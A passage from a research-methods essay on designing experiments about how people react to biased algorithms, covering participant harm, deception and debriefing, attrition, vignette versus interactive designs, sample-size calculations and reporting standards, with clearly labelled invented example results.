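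Researchers could avoid some of this harm by inventing groups, such as the red and blue loan applicants. But if the harm depends on people's past experiences, a study with invented groups may miss much of the reaction that researchers want to measure. They can instead limit the exposure by warning participants in the consent form that some evaluations may be unfair, letting them leave at any time with full base pay, and measuring distress in a small pilot before hundreds of people take part. The warning may make people more wary, but it does so equally in both conditions. If researchers can answer their question with a vignette, the risk of harm is a good reason to use one.

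### Deception and debriefing

Wang, Harper and Zhu deceived participants with random verdicts, and Dong and colleagues used deliberately wrong ones. Such deception lets researchers control who fails, but deceived participants may not believe the next study, even if it involves no deception.

A researcher can avoid most false statements by building the program she describes. If it really scores the applications and subtracts two points from women, she can truthfully say that a program will score them and that the study compares scoring methods. She is still withholding the fact that one method is biased, and she is treating women worse, so she owes them an explanation and the money.

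The debriefing should explain how the program worked and make clear that a low score does not reflect a participant's ability. Women who lost a bonus because of the bias should get it, as the careful workers did in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about. People who left early need the same message and payment, which the researcher can send through the platform.

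### What realism costs

Even a well-run interactive study can lose the participants who react most strongly to the bias. Suppose that women in the control group rate the program 4.2 on average and all of them stay. In the biased group, four in five rate it 4 and stay, while one in five would have rated it 2 but leave before the questions. The bias has lowered the true average by 0.6 points, from 4.2 to 3.6, but the researcher sees a drop of only 0.2. She can reduce the problem by paying people who abandon the task to answer a few final questions. She should also record leaving as a result, since it is one of the behaviours she wants to study.

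An interactive study usually tests fewer scenarios than a vignette study, because each one takes work to build. This matters less for a simple website than for a voice assistant or a simulated office. Once the site works, the researcher can swap in a new job advertisement and list of applicants, and randomly assign each participant to one of four jobs. She could also first test dozens of variations with vignettes, then build only the few that seem to matter.

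The researcher also has less control over what each person sees in an interactive study. A participant who writes two careless lines may think a low score is deserved, while one who spent ten minutes on the application may be furious. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but they still add noise. Scripting more of the experience reduces the noise and brings the study closer to a vignette.

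The most serious objection is that a simulation with crowdworkers may be no closer to a workplace than a vignette is. Dong and colleagues reply that crowdwork platforms are workplaces, where people earn money under digital supervision, and that remote work has made other jobs more like crowdwork. They concede that crowdworkers lack the long-term commitments and physical contact of most jobs, and that the results may not hold for drivers, dispatchers or office staff. The Minecraft experiment by Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues added some of the missing features, such as visible supervision, but participants still risked only a few pounds in an afternoon, far less than a worker who could lose a job.

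A simulated court is even less realistic, because no experimenter can put a participant's liberty at stake. For bail or sentencing, a simulation may add little to a vignette, and the money might be better spent surveying former defendants. Simulations are more useful for testing whether a particular feature of real life, such as having something to lose, changes people's reactions.

### Testing realism itself

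Hardly any study of algorithmic bias has compared a vignette with an interactive version of the same situation. A researcher can do this by randomly assigning people from one pool to four groups, which differ in whether people read about the hiring program or use it, and in whether the program is biased. Here are some invented results, on a seven-point fairness scale with a standard deviation of 1.5.

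| | Unbiased program | Biased program | Effect of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 (*d* = 0.4) |
| Interactive | 4.6 | 4.3 | −0.3 (*d* = 0.2) |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects:

(unbiased − biased in the vignette) − (unbiased − biased when interactive) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points

In this example, the effect of bias is half as large among people who use the program as among people who read about it. A researcher who tested only the biased program would have compared 4.4 with 4.3 and concluded that realism makes almost no difference.

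The two formats should match in everything except realism. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, for example, used the same pictures to show the task and the same "traffic light" to regulate people's speed, whether they worked with a real or a simulated robot. In the hiring study, vignette readers should see screenshots of the pages that the other participants use, with the same share of rejections. Everyone should agree to a session of the same length before random assignment. Otherwise, impatient people might drop out of the longer version only.

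A comparison between a vignette and an interactive study isn't fair if only one of them announces the bias. If the vignette tells everyone about the bias and only half the interactive participants notice it, an effect of 0.4 in the vignette falls to 0.2 in the interactive study, even if people who know about the bias react identically in both. The researcher can let both groups find the pattern in the list of applicants, or tell both about it in the same words after the verdict. With a larger budget, she could test both approaches on different participants and learn how much of the gap between the formats is due to noticing.

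### How many people this takes

Comparing two effects takes far more participants than estimating one. With *n* people in each group, a group's average has a standard error of 1 ÷ √*n* standard deviations. An ordinary vignette study compares two groups, and the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2 ÷ *n*), because both averages are uncertain.

Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to do so 80% of the time:

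*d* = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ *d*²

For an effect of 0.4, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.16 = 98 people per group, or 196 in all.

The crossed design combines four averages, so the standard error of the difference between the effects is √(4 ÷ *n*). Let *D* be that difference:

*D* = 2.8 × √(4 ÷ *n*), so *n* = 4 × 2.8² ÷ *D*² = 31.36 ÷ *D*²

If the effect falls from 0.4 in the vignette to 0.2 in the interactive version, *D* is 0.2. The study needs 31.36 ÷ 0.04 = 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all.

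That is 16 times as many people as in the simple vignette study. Halving the difference quadruples the number needed per group, the extra uncertainty from using four averages instead of two doubles it again, and there are twice as many groups. With 98 people per group, the researcher would detect the fall only about 17% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that there was no fall.

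Lima and colleagues paid £1.20 to each reader of their vignettes, and candidates in the hiring experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues earned £5.98 on average. At those rates, the simple study would cost about £235 and the crossed one about £11,300, before the platform's fees. Because vignette readers are paid less, the researcher can save about an eighth of the cost and keep the same statistical power by putting 1,267 people in each vignette group and 568 in each interactive one. She can also measure attitudes to algorithms in an earlier survey and adjust for them. If those attitudes correlate at 0.5 with the fairness ratings, she needs a quarter fewer people.

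Detecting differences between groups of people requires equally large samples. Ruebeck calculated that a sample of 2,664 workers could detect an effect of 6.5 percentage points on perceived discrimination. The effects on men and women, or on white and non-white workers, would have to differ by 15 to 20 points for the same sample to detect the difference. Detecting a 6.5-point difference would take roughly five to nine times as many people.

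Studies that measure behaviour can need large samples too. In the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, 33.4% of women applied when a human evaluated them and 28.8% when GPT-4o did. Detecting that gap between two separate groups would take about 1,600 women in each. The team detected it with about 590 because each woman made both decisions. But seeing both evaluators also invites people to compare them.

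### What readers need to know

To judge how widely a result applies, readers need to know who took part and what happened to them. A report should give the source, country and dates of recruitment, the number of people from the affected group, and how many people started and finished in each condition. It should say which exclusions came before random assignment and which came after. It should also include the full text and screenshots in an appendix, because a small change of wording can alter the result.

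The report of an interactive study should also say whether a program actually made the decisions, what participants stood to lose, and what the researchers told them afterwards. Kaur and colleagues provide a template for describing pay, which covers the hourly base rate, the average and median bonus, and the reasons for choosing them. The report should give the share of participants in each condition, including the unbiased one, who believed the set-up and the share who perceived bias. It should also give average ratings alongside the effects, with intervals for both.

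Finally, the researchers should name the people and settings to which they think the result applies. An invented summary for the hiring study might read:

> We recruited 1,000 women in the UK through Prolific in May 2026, and 940 finished (458 in the biased condition and 482 in the control). Each wrote one application for an office job. A program scored it, and rejection cost them £4 of a possible £10. Afterwards, 61% of women in the biased condition said that the program favoured men, compared with 14% in the control. In each condition, 88% believed that a program had scored them. We expect the results to hold for British women who do paid tasks online. We don't know whether they hold for employees or for people who have been looking for work for months.
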